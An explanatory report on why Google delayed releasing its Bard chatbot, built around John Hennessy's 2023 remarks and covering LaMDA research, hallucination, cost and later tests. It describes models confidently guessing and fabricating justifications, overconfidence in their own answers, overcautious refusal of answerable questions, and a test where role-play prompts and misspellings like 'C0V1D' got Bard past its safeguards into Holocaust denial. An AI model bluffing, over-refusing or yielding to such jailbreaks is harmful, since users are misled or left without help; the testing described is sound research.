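# John Hennessy on why Google was hesitant to release Bard

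## Google's unreleased chatbot and the arrival of ChatGPT, 2020 to February 2023

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a little over two months after the startup OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bard ran on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google had announced in 2021 but had kept almost entirely from the public. A week after the Bard announcement, John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that Google had held back because the system still gave wrong answers. Google already knew a good deal about these errors, because its researchers had published figures in January 2022 on how often known sources supported LaMDA's claims. Bard opened to users in March 2023, and Google later renamed it Gemini.

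### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it on a very large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model does not look anything up unless someone has added a tool for that.

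The training therefore rewards text that resembles other text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that describes the model, gives the example of a prompt containing the first sentences of a news article. The model continues in the style of a newspaper and adds details, but nothing ensures that they match a real event. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as fact. The problem predates chatbots, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces it back through earlier systems for translating and summarising text.

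A more exact explanation came later, from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. They compare writing true statements with the simpler job of sorting statements into true and false. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are errors. Now use the model as a sorter, counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test it on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then

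error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show what the formula implies. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the rest of the text helps to tell the right date from the others. The sorter does badly, so the model must too. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect false answers on at least a fifth of them.

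This doesn't make falsehoods inevitable, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for saying "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model for high scores is training it to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn.

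Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain these errors either. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 on questions. The models often answered wrongly and then supported the answer with a false explanation. When shown those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a wrong first word can lead the model to produce a false justification.

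### Meena and LaMDA

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, Google's first large chatbot of this kind. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Human raters marked whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot in the comparison.

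That score measures the quality of conversation and only loosely measures truth. Raters were supposed to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but the fixed set of test conversations contained no real factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. In one exchange Meena said of Fiji, "I've been there once", which can't be true of a program, and the reply counted as both sensible and specific. The specificity mark also penalised caution. A dummy program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement scored 70% for sense and zero for specificity. The researchers had a good reason to penalise such replies, since people don't want to talk to a program like that, but the score is an early example of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues later described.

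LaMDA was much bigger than Meena. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, and its training text contained 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as many as Meena's. Thoppilan and colleagues kept the measures of sense and specificity, added interestingness, and called the three together "quality". For safety, they wrote a list of objectives covering problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. A reply passed if, on every objective, at least two of three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw no violation. They also added groundedness, a measure of factual support. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, it was the percentage whose claims a rater could verify in an authoritative source.

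Increasing the model's size alone did little for safety. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the safety score from 84.8% to 88% and the groundedness score from 45% to 57.9%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples, produced larger gains and took place in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned from crowdworkers' labels to predict how people would rate a reply. The software could then generate several candidate replies, discard those with a poor predicted safety rating, and rank the rest for quality. The second stage added a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowdworkers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to fit what they found, and the model learned to imitate them by drafting an answer, issuing a query and revising. In one conversation, the draft named the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne as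 an inspiration for the painter Joan Miró, whose career was over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for this. The final reply instead mentioned Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement and included a link.

Scores for the 137-billion-parameter model, in per cent, from Thoppilan and colleagues:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After quality and safety fine-tuning | Full LaMDA, with tools |
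|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

Even with a search engine attached, a little over a quarter of the replies that made factual claims had no source to support them. This figure is only a rough guide to accuracy, because unsupported claims can be true and sources can be wrong. Roughly one reply in twenty failed on safety, but people had written the prompts to provoke failures, so ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer.

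For comparison, the researchers had crowdworkers write replies with access to search tools. LaMDA came close to them on several measures of quality and beat them on interestingness, though the researchers acknowledged that poorly paid crowdworkers are a weak benchmark for that measure. On safety and groundedness, the model remained, in the paper's words, "still far from the crowdworkers' performance".

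The printed examples of failure illustrate the problem better than the averages. LaMDA correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back moon rock. When asked how many apples remain after someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, it answered six and attached a web link. A user who knew nothing about the subject would have had little basis for telling the good answers from the bad, and the link would have made it harder. The paper describes LaMDA as a recipe from which production-ready versions might eventually come, so its developers weren't presenting it as a finished product.

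### A restricted trial, and a different training method

Google let some members of the public try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reports that the rollout began on 25 August 2022, with small groups of users in the United States who had asked for access. The app offered three narrow demonstrations: one described an imaginary visit to a place, one broke a goal into subtasks, and one talked only about dogs. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

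When the app reached Australia that October, Chung (2022) reported in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* that Google's own testers had deliberately attacked the model and found it could still produce toxic replies and stereotypes about gender and culture. It also had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones. Google had added filters, which Chung said reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

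OpenAI was meanwhile training its models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the technique uses human preferences as a reward signal. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicted which replies people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

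RLHF makes a model more helpful and better mannered, and OpenAI credited it with substantially reducing untruthful output, but it doesn't supply facts. In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI admitted that the model could give "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." It said these were hard to remove because the reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check against, and because a model trained to be more cautious refused questions it could have answered correctly. Google had measured much the same defect in LaMDA.

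### From ChatGPT to the telescope error

In early November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce text "without any controls". ChatGPT appeared four weeks later (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). OpenAI released it on 30 November as a free research preview, and more than a million people tried it within days, according to Communications of the ACM.

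At a company-wide meeting in December, one employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that the company had similar technology but more to lose. Dean said that Google was "moving more conservatively than a small startup", according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*, and that for anything resembling search "the factuality issues are really important". Bias and toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output, mattered more for other uses. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* reports Dean's example of a confident falsehood, a chatbot telling people that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal.

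The published accounts of the meeting are all based on a single report by the broadcaster CNBC, so they don't corroborate one another. Still, what Dean said about accuracy fits the LaMDA measurements. The other reason, which The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* calls "reputational risk", concerns the company's position more than the model. People went to Google for correct answers, and a chatbot that made things up under Google's name could reduce their trust in its search engine. OpenAI had no search engine to protect, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, could simply warn users not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

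Google's caution did not last long. In the week before the Bard announcement, CNBC reported that Google had asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", and Pichai promised a release "very soon" on a quarterly earnings call (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

On Monday 6 February, Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* and opened it to "trusted testers", with wider access to follow in the coming weeks. He promised that Bard's answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", which are the three headings of the LaMDA paper. He also said Bard would begin with a much smaller version of LaMDA, because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. Smaller models had been less reliable in the 2022 measurements. With all the fine-tuning and the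 search tool, groundedness was 53% at 2 billion parameters and 64.6% at 8 billion. Pichai did not give the size or any scores for the version in Bard.

On Tuesday 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, built with OpenAI's technology (Microsoft, 2023). Google held a presentation in Paris the next day. Just before it began, Reuters pointed out a mistake in a Twitter advertisement for Bard, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. The advertisement showed Bard answering a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to describe to a nine-year-old. One of the answers credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken in 2004.

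The error was a typical hallucination, a plausible but false claim about a real telescope, and whoever approved the advertisement at Google missed it. Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reported that astrophysicists corrected the claim in replies on Twitter and that an ordinary Google search returned the right answer. A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which Google was starting that week through its trusted-tester programme.

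Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% on Wednesday and closed down 7.7%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. They fell again on Thursday, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) put the two-day loss at about $170 billion. Investors had reasons to sell besides Bard's error about the telescope, which headlines blamed for the fall. RTÉ reported that the Paris presentation had failed to impress and had given no details of how or when Bard would become part of Google's search engine, one day after Microsoft had shown a chatbot already working in its own.

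## What Hennessy said in February 2023

Hennessy spoke on Monday 13 February 2023, five days after Google's presentation in Paris, at TechSurge, a summit in Mountain View, California. The venture capital firm Celesta Capital ran the event, and Axios journalist Kia Kokalitcheva interviewed him on stage. Celesta Capital's *Tech Trend Outlook* (2023) gives a partial transcript but omits the remark about Google's hesitation that made headlines, so the wording of that remark comes from press reports.

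### Always confident

Kokalitcheva first asked Hennessy what he thought of ChatGPT. He admired how well it interpreted a question and composed a reply, and said it got a lot of things right, at least superficially. The third thing that impressed him, he said, was that "it's always confident that it has the right answer even when it doesn't." He called this a flaw of the technology and said such models "can't tell whether they actually have the right answer." SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023), by a reporter who was at the summit, reports that he called this ChatGPT's chief flaw.

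He was making two claims here. The first was that ChatGPT wrote its false answers as smoothly as its true ones. The second was about how well the model can judge whether its own answers are right, which researchers call calibration. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right.

Later research suggests that "can't tell" was slightly too strong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers asked models for the probability that their answers were correct. In large enough models, these estimates tracked actual accuracy to some extent. Another method is to ask the same question several times, because right answers tend to recur while wrong ones vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai.

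These estimates are still poor, and they are worst where users most need them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found commercial models overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, with some underconfidence on easy ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depended on who had supplied it. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the model. The model therefore had some grounds for doubt but failed to apply them to its own answers. For anyone deciding in 2023 whether to release a chatbot, this differed little in practice from Hennessy's version, since the user saw only the fluent reply.

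### "Hesitant to productize this"

Tan reports in *Google didn't think its Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product* that Hennessy thought Google had been "hesitant to productize this because it didn't think it was really ready". He used "productize" to mean turning a technology into something the public can rely on and use. He added that "as a demonstration vehicle, it's a great piece of technology". In Celesta's transcript, he applied the same distinction to chatbots in general, describing them as partly "just a demo to show that this capability exists", so his judgement covered ChatGPT as well as Bard.

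The distinction is sensible. Whoever gives a demonstration can choose the questions and dismiss a failure, whereas a product has to handle whatever people type, and some of them will act on the answer. But Bard had just failed even in a demonstration, since the telescope error appeared in an advertisement, where Google controlled which question and answer to show. Tan notes that Hennessy declined to comment on the public's reaction to Bard.

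Press accounts differ on how much of the delay Hennessy attributed to wrong answers. Tan gives them as the reason, Coleman's *Google didn't believe Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product yet* gives them as part of the reason, and SiliconANGLE calls them "one reason". The weaker version is safer because two accounts support it, one of them from a reporter in the room. Coleman and SiliconANGLE also quote his explanation in the same words, that nobody wants to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things".

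A smaller difference is that D'Cruze (2023), in *'Google was hesitant'*, writes that the company "is still hesitant", while Hennessy used the past tense. By then Google had already given Bard to its trusted testers. Hennessy's explanation accounts for why Google waited before February, but not for why it stopped waiting, since he described the same faults as unsolved one week after Google had announced Bard.

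He told CNBC that companies were still working out how to build these models into products in a way that was "sensitive to correctness, as well as issues like toxicity", and that "the industry is struggling with that." The LaMDA paper and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT support his claim, although OpenAI released the chatbot despite these problems.

Hennessy also worried that people would misuse a system that works. He said the technology industry had to be more careful about the situation it creates in civil society. In the remarks D'Cruze quotes, he recalled a time when anyone who sent spam became a social pariah, and said he now received ten spam messages for every real one. He wanted the industry to think about technology's role in sustaining democracy and limiting hatred. Better accuracy would do little to solve these problems, since spammers can use a fluent and accurate model too.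 Ghahramani had raised a similar objection in November 2022.

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's underlying technology and by then Google's "chief internet evangelist", spoke at the same summit and was much harsher than Hennessy, who described a good technology at an early stage. SiliconANGLE reports that Cerf had asked ChatGPT for his own biography and found several mistakes. He compared the program to a "salad shooter", a kitchen gadget that chops vegetables and throws them together, because it mixed up facts without recognizing the errors. He thought its best use at the time was writing fiction, and answered "Snake oil" when someone asked him for better applications.

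### One to two years

Most outlets repeated the forecast that generative AI (software that produces text or images) was one to two years from being useful to the general public. Coleman quotes the phrase "a truly useful tool for the broader public", but those are CNBC's words, not Hennessy's. SiliconANGLE instead reports that useful applications in business intelligence (software that helps companies analyse their data) could come within a year or two, but that generative AI was not ready for mainstream use, at least without more guardrails.

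The two versions imply different standards, because a company can train its staff, restrict the tool to a few tasks and have someone check the output, none of which is possible with the general public. Neither outlet quotes Hennessy's own sentence, so it's unclear which he meant. On either reading, Google opened Bard to users the following month, well ahead of his schedule.

In the transcript, he also said that companies would have to "tame the cost" of the models and should build systems for particular tasks rather than one that does everything. According to SiliconANGLE, he wanted developers to make the models more resilient and rethink training, perhaps by using a curated part of the web instead of all of it. According to TDK Ventures' *Next-Level Computing Will Overcome Energy Limits*, he said at another event in 2023 that training on the entire internet was unwise "because there's a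 lot of garbage."

Cleaner data should help reduce toxic output and keep a model from copying popular misconceptions. It would help less with rare facts such as birthdays, which a model can get wrong even if all its training text is true. Narrower systems are more promising for rare facts, because a developer can test one task thoroughly and attach the right reference source to it. Google's trial app, which had a demonstration limited to conversations about dogs, applied this idea in a modest way.

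Hennessy thought AI could be used well as an "amplifier of human ability". He gave the example of someone who needs an illustration for a PowerPoint presentation, gets an imperfect one from an image generator and improves it by hand. The example suits his case because a person can quickly see whether a picture will do. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and so is much less able to correct a mistake.

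Hennessy was not sceptical about AI in general. He told Kokalitcheva that he had never seen a technology move as fast. Some people, himself included, had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was 40 or 50 years away. He now thought that "everybody's horizon has moved in by probably 10 or 20 years," which implies 20 to 40 years. His reason was that each jump in the size of the models seemed to bring new abilities, and nobody yet knew where that would level off.

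A survey of AI researchers supports him on the direction and rough size of the change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of thirteen years. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. "Everybody" was an exaggeration, though, because individual answers varied widely in both surveys.

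At an economics conference at Stanford the same year, Hennessy predicted an "Industrial Revolution on steroids", according to SIEPR's *The future of tech* (2023). This prediction is consistent with his view that Bard wasn't ready, because his doubts were about the products of early 2023.

### What he was in a position to know

Hennessy is a distinguished computer scientist, but his field is processor design rather than language models. He and David Patterson shared the 2017 Turing Award, a $1 million prize from the Association for Computing Machinery. Stanford University's *Former Stanford President wins Turing Award for contributions to computing* (2018) describes their work on reduced instruction set computers (RISC), which are faster and cheaper because they use a smaller set of simpler instructions. By 2018, 99% of the more than 16 billion processors made each year used this approach.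 This work makes him a good judge of what computation costs and how quickly the cost can fall. Measurements by Google's own researchers are better evidence of how often LaMDA was wrong than his opinion is.

His position at Alphabet is the other reason to listen to him. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as an independent director since 2004 and chair of the board since January 2018. He was still chair in April 2026. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, make the board responsible for overseeing risks to the company's product plans and reputation. If the board had similar duties in 2022, its members may well have discussed the chatbot.

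The same guidelines require directors, including the chair, to keep the board's deliberations confidential, and the board's stated view is that "management speaks for the company." In a later Stanford Review interview, *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*, Hennessy said that "the management team really leads the company" and that he helps and, he hopes, provides some useful input.

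At TechSurge, Hennessy gave a well-placed person's reading of Google's decision to hold the chatbot back. He began with "I think" and called Google "it", where someone who had taken part in the decision might have said "we". In the published remarks, he doesn't say who made the decision, when they made it or what test results they had seen. A historian would want the internal documents before treating his statement as a record.

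Hennessy also had a financial interest in how Google was seen. Alphabet's current guidelines require each director to own at least $1 million of its stock, and the share price had just fallen sharply. Saying that Google had waited out of care made it sound better than saying it had missed an opportunity. SiliconANGLE raised the conflict of interest but concluded that his experience still made him hard to dismiss. Some of his remarks were also awkward for Google, which was about to offer Bard to the public and can't have wanted its chairman to talk about wrong answers.

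Google's managers had been saying similar things. Dean had cited factual errors at the December staff meeting. In early February, Fortune (2023) quoted Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, as saying that the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". Tan reports that two days before Hennessy spoke, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search engine, warned a newspaper about convincing but false answers. This agreement makes it likely that Hennessy described the company's position correctly. It is weaker evidence that the position was the whole reason for the delay, because everyone quoted worked for the company or owned its shares.

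### Ten times the cost of a search

In a Reuters interview later that month, carried by Inquirer Business (2023), Hennessy estimated that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. An ordinary search engine builds an index of the web in advance and looks up each query in it. A language model has to run again for each token of its reply. This process, called inference, takes far more computing power.

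The same report contains figures from the bank Morgan Stanley that show what a tenfold difference could mean. Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each, which comes to $6.6 billion. If Google moved some of those searches to a language model, then

added cost = searches moved × ordinary cost per search × (cost ratio − 1)

A tenth of the searches is 330 billion, and these already cost $660 million a year. At ten times the cost per search, they would cost $6.6 billion, adding about $5.9 billion a year. That would nearly double Google's spending on search, and the increase would equal about a tenth of Alphabet's 2022 net income of nearly $60 billion.

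That is an illustration, and Morgan Stanley's own estimate was much lower. Boughedda reports that the bank's analysts expected every 10% of searches moved to language models to add about $1.2 billion in costs, or about 0.36 cents per search. They put the extra cost of a query at 0.22 to 2.2 cents. Hennessy's ratio implies 1.8 cents, near the top of that range.

In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis used hardware costs to estimate that ChatGPT cost 0.36 cents per query and that putting it into every Google search would cost $36 billion a year. They assumed 320,000 searches a second, or about 10 trillion a year, three times Morgan Stanley's count. In *Peeling The Onion's Layers* (2023), published on the day of the TechSurge interview, they cut the figure to $3 billion. They now assumed that replies would be 350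 tokens long instead of 2,000 and that a fifth of searches would not use a language model, which together bring the figure down to about $5 billion. The rest of the reduction came from Google's own chips, which they expected to be cheaper to run.

| Estimate | Searches using a language model | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hennessy's tenfold ratio with Morgan Stanley's search figures | 10% | $5.9 billion |
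| Morgan Stanley, in Boughedda | 10% | $1.2 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in Boughedda | 50% | $6 billion |
| Patel and Ahmad, ChatGPT as it stood | 100% | $36 billion |
| Patel and Ahmad, with savings | 80% | $3 billion |

Hennessy told Reuters, "It's inference costs you have to drive down," and called this "a couple year problem at worst." His estimate was about right. Google (2024) reported that it had cut the cost of queries with AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, by more than 90% in eighteen months. A cut of that size would offset a tenfold difference in cost. In July 2026, Google said on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that the cost of responses in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, was at its lowest since launch.

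In early 2023, however, these models were expensive to run, which is a plausible second reason for Google's delay. Paul Daugherty, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture, told Reuters that companies with billions of users had held back mainly because of concerns about accuracy and the difficulty of operating at that scale. Patel and Ahmad argued that Google had a much better model, PaLM, but could not afford to deploy it. Google chose a small version of LaMDA for Bard, which linked the two problems because the smaller models were cheaper to run but less reliable.

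Cost better explains why Google would keep a chatbot out of its main search engine than why it would keep one from the public altogether. Google could have limited its costs by limiting the number of users, as it did with its trial app. Hennessy treated cost as a problem for engineers to solve, and in his published remarks that month he did not give it as the reason Google had waited.

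## What happened after Bard was released, 2023 to 2026

### Five weeks of testing

Two days after Hennessy spoke at TechSurge, Sundar Pichai asked Google employees to spend two to four hours each working with Bard. Rowe (2023), in *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot*, reports that Prabhakar Raghavan told them to rewrite Bard's bad answers in a neutral tone, and only on subjects they already understood. "Bard learns best by example," he wrote in a memo. Google had improved LaMDA in much the same way, by having crowdworkers rewrite its replies. Limiting employees to subjects they knew made sense, since others would miss plausible mistakes, but it left errors uncorrected in subjects where no employee was an expert.

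At a company-wide meeting on 2 March, an employee said that language models are good at producing human-sounding text but bad at making sure it is true, and asked why Google would want search to be their first big application. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, answered that "Bard is not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). He called it a "collaborative A.I. service" and a creative companion. Another employee called the launch a knee-jerk reaction. Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

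Krawczyk's answer lowered the standard Bard had to meet, because a brainstorming partner can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. But people were still going to ask Bard factual questions, and Krawczyk admitted, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search."

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. About 80,000 employees and 10,000 outside testers already had access by then, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). If each employee spent the two to four hours Pichai had asked for, the total was 160,000 to 320,000 hours. Pichai still warned staff that day that "Things will go wrong."

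Within hours of Bard's release, security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked it which side it took in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Bard gave the embarrassing but harmless answer that it hoped the court would break up Google's monopoly. In a trial carried by Fortune (2023), an Associated Press reporter asked Bard about himself, and it got most of the basics right but gave him a false academic background. Cerf had had the same experience with ChatGPT. Few documents contain details of an ordinary person's life, so Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to get such details wrong.

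### Tests by outsiders

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, published a much harsher test on 5 April. Its researchers drew up 100 false and potentially harmful narratives on nine themes, including climate change, vaccines, antisemitism and the war in Ukraine. They spent up to 15 minutes trying to get Bard to promote each one, then recorded a prompt and the reply. A reply failed if it contained false content with no disclaimer, and counted as mixed if a disclaimer followed the false content. Bard passed only if it produced no false content on that narrative during the session.

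According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023), Bard failed on 78 of 100 narratives, gave mixed results on 18 and passed on four. It failed on all ten narratives about climate change and 19 of the 20 conspiracy theories, but on five of the ten about vaccines and five of the ten about racism. One reply was a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust, with invented evidence about an actress paid to look starved.

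Bard usually refused or disagreed when the researchers asked simple questions about these narratives. Its safeguards tended to break when they told it to play a character, or when they misspelled a keyword, writing "C0V1D" for Covid. The 78% is therefore a measure of how easily a determined person could get round the safeguards, and it can't be read as an error rate. Repeated attempts also push such a figure up quickly. If each prompt works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

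chance that at least one of n prompts works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten independent attempts has a 15% chance of getting past a chatbot's refusals, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. So a chatbot could refuse 85 of every 100 bad prompts and still do about as badly as Bard did.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave Bard 100 simply worded requests for content about known false narratives. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that Bard wrote misleading essays on about 76 of the narratives and debunked the rest. OpenAI's chatbots had done worse in NewsGuard's earlier research, in which GPT-4 went along with all 100 narratives.

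Hennessy had said that nobody wants to release a system that says wrong or toxic things, and in both tests Bard did so on request. The tests are even more relevant to his worry about misuse, since the prompts were the kind a propagandist might write. Neither test measured how often Bard misled people who asked honest questions. It is also unclear which model the researchers tested, because Google replaced LaMDA with the larger PaLM around this time (Meyer, 2023, *It’s time for Sundar Pichai to step up*).

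### The internal review

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had tried to stop the release. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints the article, which draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed.

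According to the article, Google also scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready, and some categories, such as child safety, required a score of 100%. In December 2022, after Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that other categories might not need to be perfect. She suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. According to the employees, Google's leaders also thought the public would forgive faults in a product that the company called an experiment.

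In a risk evaluation submitted in March, members of Gennai's team said that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled them. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

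Anonymous complaints about an employer deserve some caution, but Gennai disputed only who had made the decision. She didn't deny that her reviewers had warned against the launch or that the company went ahead anyway. Hennessy's view that Bard wasn't ready therefore matched what its reviewers concluded a month later, when they reviewed the product itself. Others at Google thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. NewsGuard's comparison gives some support to the second claim. Some also believed that feedback from an early public release would improve the technology faster.

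### Checking Bard with Google

Google openly acknowledged Bard's errors that spring. Pichai told CBS in April that Bard's hallucinations were expected and that "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem." Asked whether it could be solved, he said this was a matter of intense debate but he thought there would be progress. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, note that Bard now had a "Google it" button, which let users check an answer by ordinary search.

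In July Debbie Weinstein, managing director of Google UK, gave the same advice to the BBC. She said Google was encouraging people to use its search engine to check what Bard told them, and that Bard was "not really the place" to look up particular facts. According to *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard* (Prakash, 2023), Google admitted on Bard's homepage that the chatbot would not always be right, but didn't tell people there to check everything by search.

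The advice was honest, but in giving it, a senior Google executive conceded most of Hennessy's point. Hennessy's test for a product was whether the public could rely on it, and the executive was telling people to rely on something else for facts. Anyone who follows the advice has to do the search that Bard might have saved them. The objection matters much less for drafting or brainstorming, because a suggested party theme doesn't need fact-checking.

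### Two failures in 2024

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and added an image generator, which produced historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse Nazis. Google paused the feature. Pichai told staff that the images had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and Alphabet lost $90 billion in market value, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Brin, a Google co-founder, said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through a lack of thorough testing. He said the corrected version was at least 80% better on the cases Google had tried. A year earlier Google had put 80,000 employees to work on Bard, but it evidently did not take the same care with every new feature.

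The second failure was in Google Search in May 2024, shortly after Google began showing AI Overviews at the top of results to users across the United States. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from a satirical article. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged the errors in a blog post, said some of the shared screenshots were fake, and announced limits on the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead.

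The system had taken these answers from a joke source and treated them as serious, so they weren't hallucinations in the usual sense. Weinstein had directed people to Google Search to check the chatbot's answers ten months earlier, but the search page now had an AI-written answer at the top that also needed checking.

### The forecast, measured by use

The one to two years that Hennessy forecast ended in February 2025, whether he meant usefulness to the public or to businesses. The most complete figures for Gemini's use are from the period just after that. The app had more than 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to Google (2025). On 11 August 2026, the company announced in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* that the app had become the fastest-growing product in Google's history. Alphabet repeated the figure of more than 1 billion in its results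 on 28 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, calculates the year's growth as 54%.

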